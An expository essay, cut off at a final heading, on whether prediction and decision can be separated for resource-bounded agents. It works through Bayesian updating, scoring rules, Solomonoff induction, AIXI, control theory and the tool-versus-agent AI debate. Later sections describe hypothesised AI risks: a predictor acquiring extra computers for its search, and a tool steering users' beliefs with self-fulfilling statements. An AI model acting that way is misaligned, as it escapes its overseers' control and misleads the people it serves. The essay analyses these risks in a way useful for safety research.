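# Whether Prediction and Decision Can Be Separated for Resource-Bounded Agents

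## What it would mean to separate prediction from decision

Prediction means assigning probabilities to what is or will be true, and decision means choosing among available options. We judge predictions by their accuracy and decisions by how well their results serve a goal. Different people often handle the two, as when a weather service forecasts the chance of rain and each listener decides what to do about it. An agent with unlimited time and memory could do both in that order, working out how likely everything is before considering what it wants. People and computers cannot, because they have to choose which observations to make and which lines of reasoning to follow before they have a forecast, and those choices look a lot like decisions.

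Whether prediction and decision can still be separated when an agent's resources are limited is a question for probability theory and the theory of rational choice. It has come to matter in practice because some AI researchers now propose to build very capable systems that only predict.

### Probability, utility and an umbrella

Bayesian epistemology, the study of degrees of belief, rests on two rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). First, an agent's probabilities over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the agent sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The probabilities before the evidence are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior.

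Someone about to leave for a long walk can work out how likely rain is without considering whether to take an umbrella or how much she minds getting wet. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.3 and believes that dark clouds precede 70 percent of rainy afternoons and 20 percent of dry ones. There are then four possibilities: rain after dark clouds (0.21), rain without them (0.09), dark clouds but no rain (0.14), and neither (0.56). When she sees dark clouds, the two possibilities without them drop to zero. The other two sum to 0.35, and dividing each by 0.35 gives 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry walk. Bayes' theorem is the same calculation in one line: 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.35 = 0.6.

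What she minds enters through a utility function, a set of numbers for how much she prefers each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* supplies some for this very walk. If she takes the umbrella she stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 in either weather. If she leaves it, the walk is worth 0 in rain and 10 without. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

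EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Suppose a second walker has the same forecast but values getting soaked at 2, carrying the umbrella at 4, and staying dry without it at 8. For him, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it. The two walkers should choose differently even though they hold the same probabilities and rank the outcomes in the same order.

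The first walker does better with the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one half, and the second only when it exceeds two thirds, so at 0.6 only the first should take it. Both used the same forecast, and the forecaster did not need to know either walker's utilities. This is the separation of prediction from decision in its simplest form. But the first walker needed to know only that the chance was above one half, and if the calculation had been long, she might sensibly have stopped once she knew that.

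### Grading a forecast without knowing its use

A forecaster who doesn't know anyone's goals still needs a standard. A scoring rule provides one by assigning a number to each forecast based on what happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

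Some natural rules fail this test. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a reward proportional to the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose she is 80 percent sure of rain. If she reports 80 percent, her average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (the supplement prints 0.64 because it drops the second term). If she exaggerates and reports 100 percent, her average reward rises to 0.8.

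The logarithmic score cures this by paying the logarithm of that probability. An 80 percent forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if rain comes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Zero is the best possible score. For a forecaster who really is 80 percent sure, the averages run as follows:

| Reported chance of rain | Average proportional reward | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.59 |
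| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The last entry is so harsh because she runs a one-in-five risk of having given zero probability to the truth. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only where q equals p, so she maximizes her expected score only by reporting what she believes. The total score is also the same whether one scores the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one joint question or as two in succession. Developers use this score to train language models to predict text.

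Yudkowsky and Soares use these results to contrast prediction with steering, which means choosing actions or thoughts because of where they are expected to lead. They argue in the supplement that forecasters who start from the same information agree more as they improve, because their forecasts are checked against the same reality. Improving at steering does not produce the same agreement, since two equally skilled generals may be fighting for opposite ends.

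That holds for forecasters who are nearly perfect, but the choice of rule begins to matter for those who are further off. Suppose the correct probability is 0.8, and two hurried forecasters report 0.6 and 0.95. Under the logarithmic score, 0.6 does better, with an average of −0.59 against −0.64. Under the Brier score, another strictly proper rule, the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and event, and 0.95 does better, with an average penalty of 0.18 against 0.20. The best forecast is the same under both rules, but they rank mistakes differently, which matters only to forecasters who cannot avoid making them.

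### What limited computation changes

The walker's update took only a few multiplications. Usually the posterior is harder to compute, even though the prior and the evidence determine it, just as a number determines its prime factors but finding them can be hard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, gives the example in its chapter *Bounded Rationality* of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts, so by the rules of probability everyone should already be confident of it, but hardly anyone is.

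*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will print. The uncertainty is empirical if we don't know the program's input, such as the result of an unseen coin toss, and only observation removes it. If we know both the program and its input but haven't worked out the output, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical, and we can remove it by thinking alone.

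Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Suppose the digit is 7. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, so "the digit is 7" follows from "1 + 1 = 2". Since a conclusion can never be less probable than a premise that implies it, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Real reasoners, however, can change their minds by calculating. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity entailed the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had made no new observation. The updating rule of the previous pages, read in the usual way, does not allow this change.

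Memory is also limited. To hold arbitrary probabilities over just 50 logically independent yes-or-no statements, an agent must store a number for all but one of the 2^50 combinations of answers, or about 1.1 quadrillion numbers.

A resource-bounded agent is one whose time, memory, computation or data are limited enough to affect what it can conclude. The idea owes most to the economist Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, puts it as an equation:

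V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

Here π is a program, meaning any procedure that turns what the agent perceives into what it does. U(π) measures how well the program performs in its environment, and C(π) measures the resources it uses to run. The equation evaluates whole programs, whereas expected utility evaluates single acts. An unbounded agent would bet any sum on the correct millionth digit of pi. For a bounded agent, a program that assigns a probability of one tenth to each possible digit, instead of calculating the answer, may well be better.

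Icard notes that when the "actions" are simply guesses about the state of the world, the utility U(π) can be a measure of accuracy. So a forecaster with limited resources has something to maximise, but it may be accuracy alone. She must still weigh the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and the value of computation, which is the expected gain from further thought, net of the resources it uses. Much of the disagreement about separation is over whether this weighing makes her a decision-maker in any sense that matters.

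### Separate in meaning, in design or in capability

People who ask whether prediction and decision can be separated may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one does not answer the others.

A philosopher who asks whether prediction and decision can be separated is probably asking about meaning, that is, whether we can define and judge beliefs without mentioning goals. Suppose a person gives a statement a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.30. One traditional objection is that she will lose money. She should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false, so she spends $105 to collect $100 whatever happens. This "Dutch book" argument uses her choices to show that her beliefs are faulty. It assumes that people bet according to their confidence, which isn't true of anyone who hates to gamble.

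The rival objection is that her probabilities are less accurate than they could be. If truth is scored as 1 and falsehood as 0, and the squared errors of her two probabilities are added up, the pair 0.725 and 0.275, which sums to 1, has a smaller total error than hers whether the statement is true (0.1513 against 0.1525) or false (1.0513 against 1.0525). This comparison doesn't involve money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes such arguments from betting arguments because they appeal to "purely epistemic utility". If these arguments succeed, beliefs can be judged by a standard separate from the choices they lead to. An opposing tradition, running through Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, starts from an agent's preferences among options and derives probabilities and utilities together from the pattern.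 It treats beliefs as part of a description of the agent's choices.

Engineers tend to ask whether one component can make predictions without being told the goal, and without making the decisions that rely on it worse. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe such a component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its prior, class of models and data are meant to determine its outputs, with no influence from any utility function over the consequences of those outputs. It only approximates the posterior, and the available computation limits how closely. In a companion paper, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier trained on the logarithmic score has no goal, but that one that gives double weight to a single class has a preference.

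In the umbrella example, such a preference skews the forecast towards one user's worries and misleads another user. Doubling the weight on rain when its true probability is 0.6 raises the best-scoring report to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. The first walker still takes her umbrella, but the second, whose threshold is two thirds, now takes his too and gets 4 instead of 4.4. Meeting the "at no loss" condition is the harder part of the design question, because a component without information about the goal cannot determine when a rough answer is enough.

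Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related distinction between a "tool", which calculates the best action and displays it, and an "agent", which calculates the best action and carries it out. This separates deciding from executing rather than predicting from deciding, because calculating the best action already requires a goal.

The capability question is whether a system that only predicts can match one that also acts, given similar resources. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disagrees with Karnofsky and argues that agents will be better even at inference, since they can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute. It also gives a short proof that agents can do no worse, because an agent with enough data to learn when to decline to act can always do so. The proof does not establish how large the advantage is. Garrabrant and colleagues'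 algorithm shows some of what a system can predict without making such choices. It assigns probabilities to every statement of arithmetic and improves them indefinitely, although it does not "think about what to think about". By their own account, it is also wasteful and impractical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, treat accuracy as a standard independent of goals, but deny that anyone could build a superhuman predictor that does not steer. Those who think prediction can be done first and decision afterwards answer yes on design, because one component can approximate the posterior without reference to any goal and another can apply the utilities later. Those who think a limited predictor must also make decisions answer no on capability, because good forecasts depend on well-chosen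 experiments and thoughts. On meaning, those who think belief and choice cannot be told apart deny that an agent's probabilities can be identified without reference to its preferences.

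## The view that prediction can be done first and decision afterwards

The two walkers could share one forecast because an ideal agent's problem splits into two calculations. Write e for the agent's evidence, s for a possible state of the world and a for an act. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility:

best act = the a that maximises Σ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

The posterior comes from Bayes' theorem:

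P(s | e) = P(e | s) × P(s) / P(e)

The utility function U appears in the first formula but not in the second, so an agent with unlimited computation can finish the second calculation before it starts the first. If the act influences the state, the agent needs a separate posterior for each act, P(s | e, a), but it can still compute all of them without U. The view that prediction can come first depends on this factorisation, as does the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

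The best act need not match the most probable state. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 percent. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, while treating a healthy patient or testing her further has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if the doctor sends her home and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 if he treats her or tests her further, so he should do one of the latter even though she is probably healthy.

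### Solomonoff's universal predictor

The doctor already knows what the possibilities are and roughly how common each one is, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has no such prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for an agent that assumes only that some computer program could calculate the probabilities of what it will observe.

His scheme treats the agent's observations as one long string of symbols, and each hypothesis as a program that gives a probability to every possible string. If K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis h, the prior probability of h is 2^−K(h). A 10-bit hypothesis gets 1/1,024, and each further bit halves that. The predictor then averages over all the hypotheses:

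ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(h) × h(x)

Here h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to the string x.

It takes only a few steps to show how well this works. Suppose the true hypothesis μ is deterministic, so it gives the observed string a probability of 1. The average includes μ's own term, so ξ(x) can never fall below 2^−K(μ), however long the string grows. But ξ(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each symbol in turn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the predictor's logarithmic penalties, added up over all time, come to at most K(μ) × ln 2. The probability it puts on wrong symbols never exceeds the logarithmic penalty, which gives the error bound:

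Σ (1 − probability given to the symbol that came) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the total probability that the predictor puts on wrong symbols is at most 693, so over a million symbols it averages less than a tenth of a percent per symbol. When the true hypothesis is probabilistic, the same limit applies to the expected total of a squared distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes in any computable world where someone who knew the true probabilities would make finitely many. None of these proofs uses a utility function.

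The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a 500-bit interpreter can translate one language into another, switching between them raises the limit by at most 500 × ln 2, or about 347.

Nobody can run this predictor, because it is not computable. If we run any program that predicts binary sequences and write down the opposite of each prediction, we get a computable sequence on which that program is always wrong, so no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. However, a program can learn to predict every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than, say, 2^n steps to generate, a result of Shane Legg's that Hibbard discusses in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*. That should cover anything our universe could produce, since 2^n passes 10^120, one estimate of the number of operations the universe has ever performed, at about n = 400. But Hibbard points out that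 the predictor in Legg's proof would need more computing time than the universe allows.

### How AIXI adds a planner

Solomonoff's predictor observes but does not act. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined, adds a separate planning step. In each round AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. It aims for the largest total reward by some final round m:

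action in round t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(percepts | past, actions)

Each Σ sums over the possible next percepts, and each max picks the best action in response. The goal enters only through the bracketed sum of rewards, so replacing that sum with another function of the percepts would change AIXI's goal without changing the predictor ξ.

Suppose AIXI must pull one of two levers in each round. The right-hand lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The left-hand lever always gives 1 under one hypothesis, which has posterior probability 0.4, and always gives 0 under another, which has probability 0.6. With one round left, AIXI should pull the right-hand lever, because the left-hand lever's expected reward is only 0.4. With two rounds left, AIXI should try the left-hand lever first. If it gives 1, AIXI pulls it again for a total of 2, and if it gives 0, AIXI switches and collects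 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 for pulling the right-hand lever twice.

AIXI gives up an expected 0.1 of reward in the first round to learn how the left-hand lever works. The planner chooses this experiment, and the predictor's probability is 0.4 whether one round remains or two. The view therefore has a good answer to the objection that agents have to choose their evidence. Choosing evidence is another decision, which the planner can make using the predictor's probabilities.

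AIXI is not computable either, because it contains ξ. Replacing ξ with something simpler would still leave a very large search. With two actions and two possible percepts per round, planning 20 rounds ahead requires considering 4^20 histories, or about 1.1 trillion.

### The separation principle in control theory

Engineers use a version of this split that runs on ordinary hardware. Consider a drone that should hover over a fixed point, with a noisy position sensor and motors that use power. The standard theory assumes that the drone's motion is linear in its current state and the motor command, that the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian, and that the penalty to be minimized is quadratic in the distance from the target and the size of the command. Under these assumptions, the best possible controller has two parts, a result called the separation principle. A Kalman filter computes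 the posterior mean of the drone's state, and a feedback rule turns that estimate into a command as if the estimate were exact.

Take a single step along a line, with the target at 0. Before the sensor reading, the drone's position has a variance of 2, and the sensor's error has a variance of 1. The filter moves its estimate by 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 of the gap between the reading and the prediction, which leaves a variance of 2/3. Suppose the new estimate is 3 metres. If r is the price of power, the controller should choose the command u that minimises

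E[(x + u)² + r u²] = (3 + u)² + 2/3 + r u²

The uncertainty adds 2/3 whatever the command is, so the best command is −3/(1 + r), which is −2 when r is 0.5 and −1 when r is 2. An engineer who learns that power has become more expensive has to change the feedback rule but not the filter.

Over many steps, the argument also requires that today's command not affect tomorrow's uncertainty. The proof in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) shows that this holds because the filter includes the known command in its prediction, so the command cancels out of the estimation error. The total expected cost then equals a constant plus a squared penalty for departing from the feedback rule, and following the rule reduces that penalty to zero. The filter's settings depend on the dynamics, the sensor and the noise, and the controller's depend on the dynamics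 and the cost.

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, report that early proofs in continuous time often assumed the cancellation without further argument. It needs one because a nonlinear feedback rule makes the sensor readings non-Gaussian, and a proof has to show that such a rule doesn't extract extra information from them. Their proof covers feedback loops in which every possible noise path leads to exactly one outcome, and it extends beyond Gaussian noise to disturbances that include sudden jumps.

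With other cost functions, the controller may need more than the mean. If the drone hovers beside a wall, for example, the probability that it is a metre closer than the estimate matters. The estimator can then pass on the whole posterior, as in the general form of the principle that *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes. The estimator still doesn't need to know the cost function. According to the same paper, whether the principle applies depends mainly on what information is available for each decision.

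### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost in which the principle fails. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes it with his original numbers. The starting number is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A first controller observes it exactly and may change it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the change. A second controller observes the changed number through noise with variance 1 and estimates it, and the squared error of the estimate is added to the cost.

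The problem is difficult only because the second controller has no memory of the first one's observation. If it had that observation too, it could work out the changed number exactly. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) confirms that the first controller could then do nothing and the total cost would be zero.

Without it, the best pair of linear rules costs about 0.96, hardly better than having the first controller do nothing. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, its moves cost 0.40 on average. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and it errs so rarely that its errors add almost nothing to the cost. The total is less than half the best linear cost because the first controller's action now also works as a signal. Lu and Li cite a proof by Mitter and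 Sahai that, for other values of the spread and the price, rules of this kind can beat the best linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

Lu and Li proved exactly when linear rules are best. With a standard deviation of 5, the weight on the first controller's effort must be at least about 3.9, nearly a hundred times Witsenhausen's 0.04. At a weight of 4, the first controller should leave the number almost unchanged, and the second should multiply its reading by 0.96, so a reading of 1 gives an estimate of 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every number to 5 or −5, the same reading from the same sensor gives an estimate of almost exactly 5. An engineer therefore needs to know the weight on the first controller's effort to design the second controller's estimator.

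The factorisation still holds here. Once the first controller's rule is fixed, the second controller's estimate is an ordinary posterior mean, which involves no utility function. But the rule supplies the prior, and the rule depends on the cost function. A single agent that cannot remember all its evidence is in much the same position as the two controllers, because at each moment it must choose what to record for later use.

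### Why good predictors should agree

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the distinction differently, arguing that forecasters agree more as they improve, while steerers need not. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine training a model to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Whatever method the developers use, a model that scores well will expect blue, grey or black, not plaid. More data and computing power may remove any remaining mistakes without anyone having to find the cause.

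Yudkowsky and Soares use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to support their claims about steering. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes have high utility, so two agents can satisfy its conditions and pursue opposite ends. Yudkowsky and Soares take it to show that an efficient agent has probabilities as well as a utility function, although the theorem assumes the probabilities of the gambles are already known.

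They also argue that it is inefficient to let one kind of work affect the other. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose he then refuses a rabbit's offer to fetch them for a small fee. He has either passed up a bargain on grapes he wanted or wasted energy jumping for grapes he didn't want.

Solomonoff's bound makes the prediction half of the argument precise. Two universal predictors that use different programming languages start with different priors, but each has a finite limit on its total error. If they observe the same string, their forecasts for it must therefore converge. The limit doesn't determine when this happens, since a predictor can make its mistakes late as well as early. Planning has no similar theorem, because no amount of evidence counts against a utility function.

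In an online discussion in December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that prediction and planning "remain incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He accepted that human brains reuse predictive machinery to send control signals, but blamed this on bad design. He also mocked theories that put prediction and planning into one equation, comparing them to a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and founding year. One reply objected that a planner often has to predict its own future choices.

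Active inference is a theory that explains both perception and action by a single quantity. In the version presented in Corva's *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), an agent picks the plan with the highest sum of two terms, the information it expects to gain and how well it expects its observations to match its preferences. When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, every plan brings the same amount of information, so the first term doesn't affect the choice. The agent then behaves like a Kalman filter attached to a separate controller. So under the conditions of the separation principle, the agent estimates and plans separately even though its equation adds the two terms together.

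### Free inference and given evidence

All these results ignore the computation that inference requires. Solomonoff's bound counts errors but not computing time, and AIXI's planner can query its predictor about trillions of histories with no limit on computation. Engineers can use the theorem for the drone because its inference takes little computation. A filter for 12 state variables has to store only 12 means and 78 variances and covariances, however many readings have come in. When the dynamics are nonlinear, the posterior usually has no such short summary. The engineer then has to choose an approximation, and the control objective affects her design of the estimator. She would want the estimator to be most accurate about positions near the wall if the drone flies beside one, while the angle of tilt may matter more if it carries a camera.

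The results also assume that the agent does not choose its evidence. Under the separation principle, the sensor is equally informative whatever the controller does. Corva's example changes only this assumption, by making the variance of the sensor's error 1 + x², so readings get worse further from 0. If the drone stays at 0, the filter reduces its variance from 2 to 2/3, as before. If the drone moves to 2, the variance of the sensor's error rises to 5, and the filter can reduce its variance only to 1.43. Commands therefore affect both where the drone goes and how much the filter can reduce its variance.

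When a controller's commands affect what it learns, treating its estimate as exact usually makes it perform worse than it could, because it ignores the value of the information its commands produce. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) explain this in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* and identify exceptions, in which a command changes what the controller learns but not its expected future performance.

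The loss can be severe. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study sensors whose readings depend on the product of the command and the state. In one of their cases the initial estimate is 0, so the standard controller issues a command of 0. The reading is then pure noise, which leaves the estimate at 0, and the controller keeps issuing 0 however far the true state drifts. Sattar and colleagues show that the Kalman filter still computes the correct posterior from the evidence it receives. The controller fails because it chooses commands without considering how they affect that evidence.

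A planner like AIXI's would avoid this trap by taking into account what each command would reveal. But then the agent's goal determines which evidence its predictor receives, and the convergence argument applies only to predictors that receive the same evidence. An agent that cannot go a single round without payment will keep pulling the right-hand lever, and its probability that the left-hand lever pays will stay at 0.4 however good its inference is.

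## The view that a limited predictor must also make decisions

Some writers regard prediction and decision as different kinds of work but deny that a capable system with limited time and data could do only one of them. An agent learns nothing from an action it doesn't take or a calculation it doesn't run, so they argue that even a predictor must choose which ones to pursue. They developed this view in a long argument over whether developers could build a powerful AI that only gave advice.

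### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Karnofsky described "tool" AI in a 2011 discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. He developed the idea in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, since it doesn't maximise anything by getting the driver onto a particular road.

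In the discussion with Tallinn, he had sketched how a far more capable version might work. The program goes through every possible action and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data. It scores the outcomes with a utility function inferred from the user's request, then reports the action with the highest score. Carrying out the action would be a separate step, which a programmer could omit.

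Yudkowsky had already objected to AIs that only answer questions. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, he wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and then find one answer among all the responses it could give. Karnofsky thought this was vague and pointed out that modern software runs as a tool. Others worried that a tool would have to gather data itself. Karnofsky replied that it could treat its data as fixed and, where more would help, display what to collect and why. Once its proposals had proved sound, people might let it collect some kinds of data unsupervised.

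That answer works for large, infrequent choices. If a tool recommends a clinical trial, doctors can take a month to consider it. But nobody can review the millions of small choices a program makes about what to calculate next.

### Why a planner cannot check everything

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route, and said he would build such a planner around a search method like A*, which extends the most promising partial routes first, ranking each by the time used so far plus an estimate of the time remaining. A faster version multiplies the estimate by some factor but may miss the best route. With a factor of 1.5, it might return a one-hour route when the best takes 40 minutes. A tourist may not mind, but an ambulance driver would, so the designer needs to know something about the user's goals to choose the factor.

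The search also determines which forecasts the program needs. Suppose a city has 100,000 stretches of road and the search for one trip examines 2,000 of them. The program needs traffic forecasts only for those 2,000, and which 2,000 depends on the driver's destination.

Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can predict exactly what a sequence of turns will do to the cube, but finding the shortest solution is still very hard. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20. A planner with limited computation will give an answer that depends on its search method as well as its utility function. To improve on those researchers' results, it would have to do original research and write its own programs.

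Displaying the answer is also complicated. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions. If designers respond by rewarding the program for plans that people can understand, they give it a goal about people's beliefs. The program might then meet that goal with a statement that comes true because people believe it. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the program should predict what happens if people carry out a plan or what happens if it displays the plan. The second prediction has to include people's reaction to the display.

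Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might be the best design, but denied that it was the obvious one or that it would spare its builders the hard work on safety. He also thought Karnofsky had overestimated how common advice-giving software is. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without a person's approval.

### Five levels of action

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued mainly about safety. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, asked which kind of system would perform better. Part of Gwern's answer is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of every trade, no improvement in the software can more than double the speed of trading. By about 2007, human players in "advanced chess", where people choose among moves that computers suggest, were losing games through their own errors, including misclicks.

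These cases show that agents are better at getting things done, which few people would dispute. Gwern also makes the more surprising claim that agents are better at inference, because a system can improve its conclusions by making choices at several levels. Most of the examples come from neural networks of the 2010s.

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | What to work on, and for how long | A network runs more steps on the hard parts of a problem |
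| In training | Which examples to use next, and how far to adjust | A learned rule changes the learning rate as training proceeds |
| In choosing data | What to collect or label | A classifier with 99 photos of dogs and 1 of a cat asks for more cats |
| In designing the network | Its size, layers and settings | One network searches for a better design for another |
| In the environment | What to do there | AlphaGo, a Go program, plays against itself and reaches positions absent from human games |

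A system could make the choices in the first two rows, and probably the fourth, and remain a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it would still only display its results. But these choices are decisions, even if accuracy is the only goal they serve.

The choice of how long to compute also depends on goals other than accuracy. A network trained only to reduce its errors will use all the time available on every problem, so developers add a penalty for each step. Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of hardware and on how useful the results are to people. A step that lowers the chance of error by one percentage point is worth a penny to someone who would lose £1 from an error, and £10 to someone who would lose £1,000.

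AlphaGo is ambiguous evidence for this view. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, and self-play then took it from professional to superhuman strength. But self-play also changed the objective from matching human moves to winning, and even a perfect predictor of human moves would play like a human. Positions that human players avoid provide better evidence about inference. Networks trained only on human games can misjudge an opponent who copies every move, because that strategy is too poor to appear in the records. A system that explores will encounter this strategy and learn the right response.

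Exploration helps most when success is rare. Suppose a robot arm needs ten correct movements in a row to grip a cup, with ten options for each. Only one sequence in ten billion succeeds, so a recording of a million random sequences would almost certainly contain no successful grip. An agent that can tell after each movement whether it was correct needs at most a hundred attempts. A recording of people picking up cups would also solve the problem, but only because those people had already learned how.

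Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, so the program changes the traffic it forecasts. Google earns money when people use it, and presumably tests different versions on users and keeps those that increase use. Over time this process selects for effects in the world, so Gwern calls the program a "secret agent" even though it only displays routes.

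### Whether an agent can always do as well as a tool

The essay's short proof is that an agent can imitate a tool by taking no action except to communicate. This is correct for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, because the best option in a larger set can't be worse than the best in a smaller one. A real agent, however, has to find out from limited data whether acting helps.

Suppose a tool and an agent both estimate an unknown probability, which is actually one half, and each can make 100 observations. The tool uses all 100 for its estimate, so its expected squared error is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The agent first uses 20 to find out whether it can get better observations by choosing them itself. If it can't, the remaining 80 give an expected squared error of 0.25/80 = 0.0031, a quarter more than the tool's. If it can, and each chosen observation is as informative as two ordinary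 ones, the expected squared error is 0.25/160 = 0.0016. On average, the agent has a lower error than the tool only if the initial chance that choosing helps is more than 40 percent.

With 10,000 observations, the same test would raise the error by only 0.2 percent if it failed, and it would be worth running even if the chance of success were one in 200. Gwern states this condition and adds that the agent needs a long enough future to benefit from its exploration. Gwern also concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and use up data learning how to choose. The argument therefore becomes less convincing as resources become scarcer.

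### Impure predictors

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the distinction between prediction and steering, but they reach much the same conclusion as Gwern. In a passage on "impure predictors" in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a mind can have both probabilities and a direction of steering without having a separate part for each. To predict some part of the physical world, a scientist may need to discover the equations that govern it, and to do that she may need to run an experiment. While building the apparatus, she may realise that she needs stronger magnets and have to change her plan. Yudkowsky and Soares count thinking as steering too, because choosing which thoughts to have, and in what order, takes strategy.

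This argument is stronger for thoughts than for experiments, because a predictor could leave the experiments to people, as Karnofsky proposed, and lose mainly speed, while it has to order its own thoughts. But the amount of steering must vary a great deal with the problem. Predicting the next frame from Yudkowsky and Soares's webcam takes hardly any strategy, while discovering a new law of physics takes a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate where between the two a predictor would begin to need long-term plans.

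Proponents of this view worry that training a predictor for accuracy corrects its forecasts without correcting where it steers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. A program that manages its own search might plan which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might then find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers.

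### Byrnes on prediction and reward

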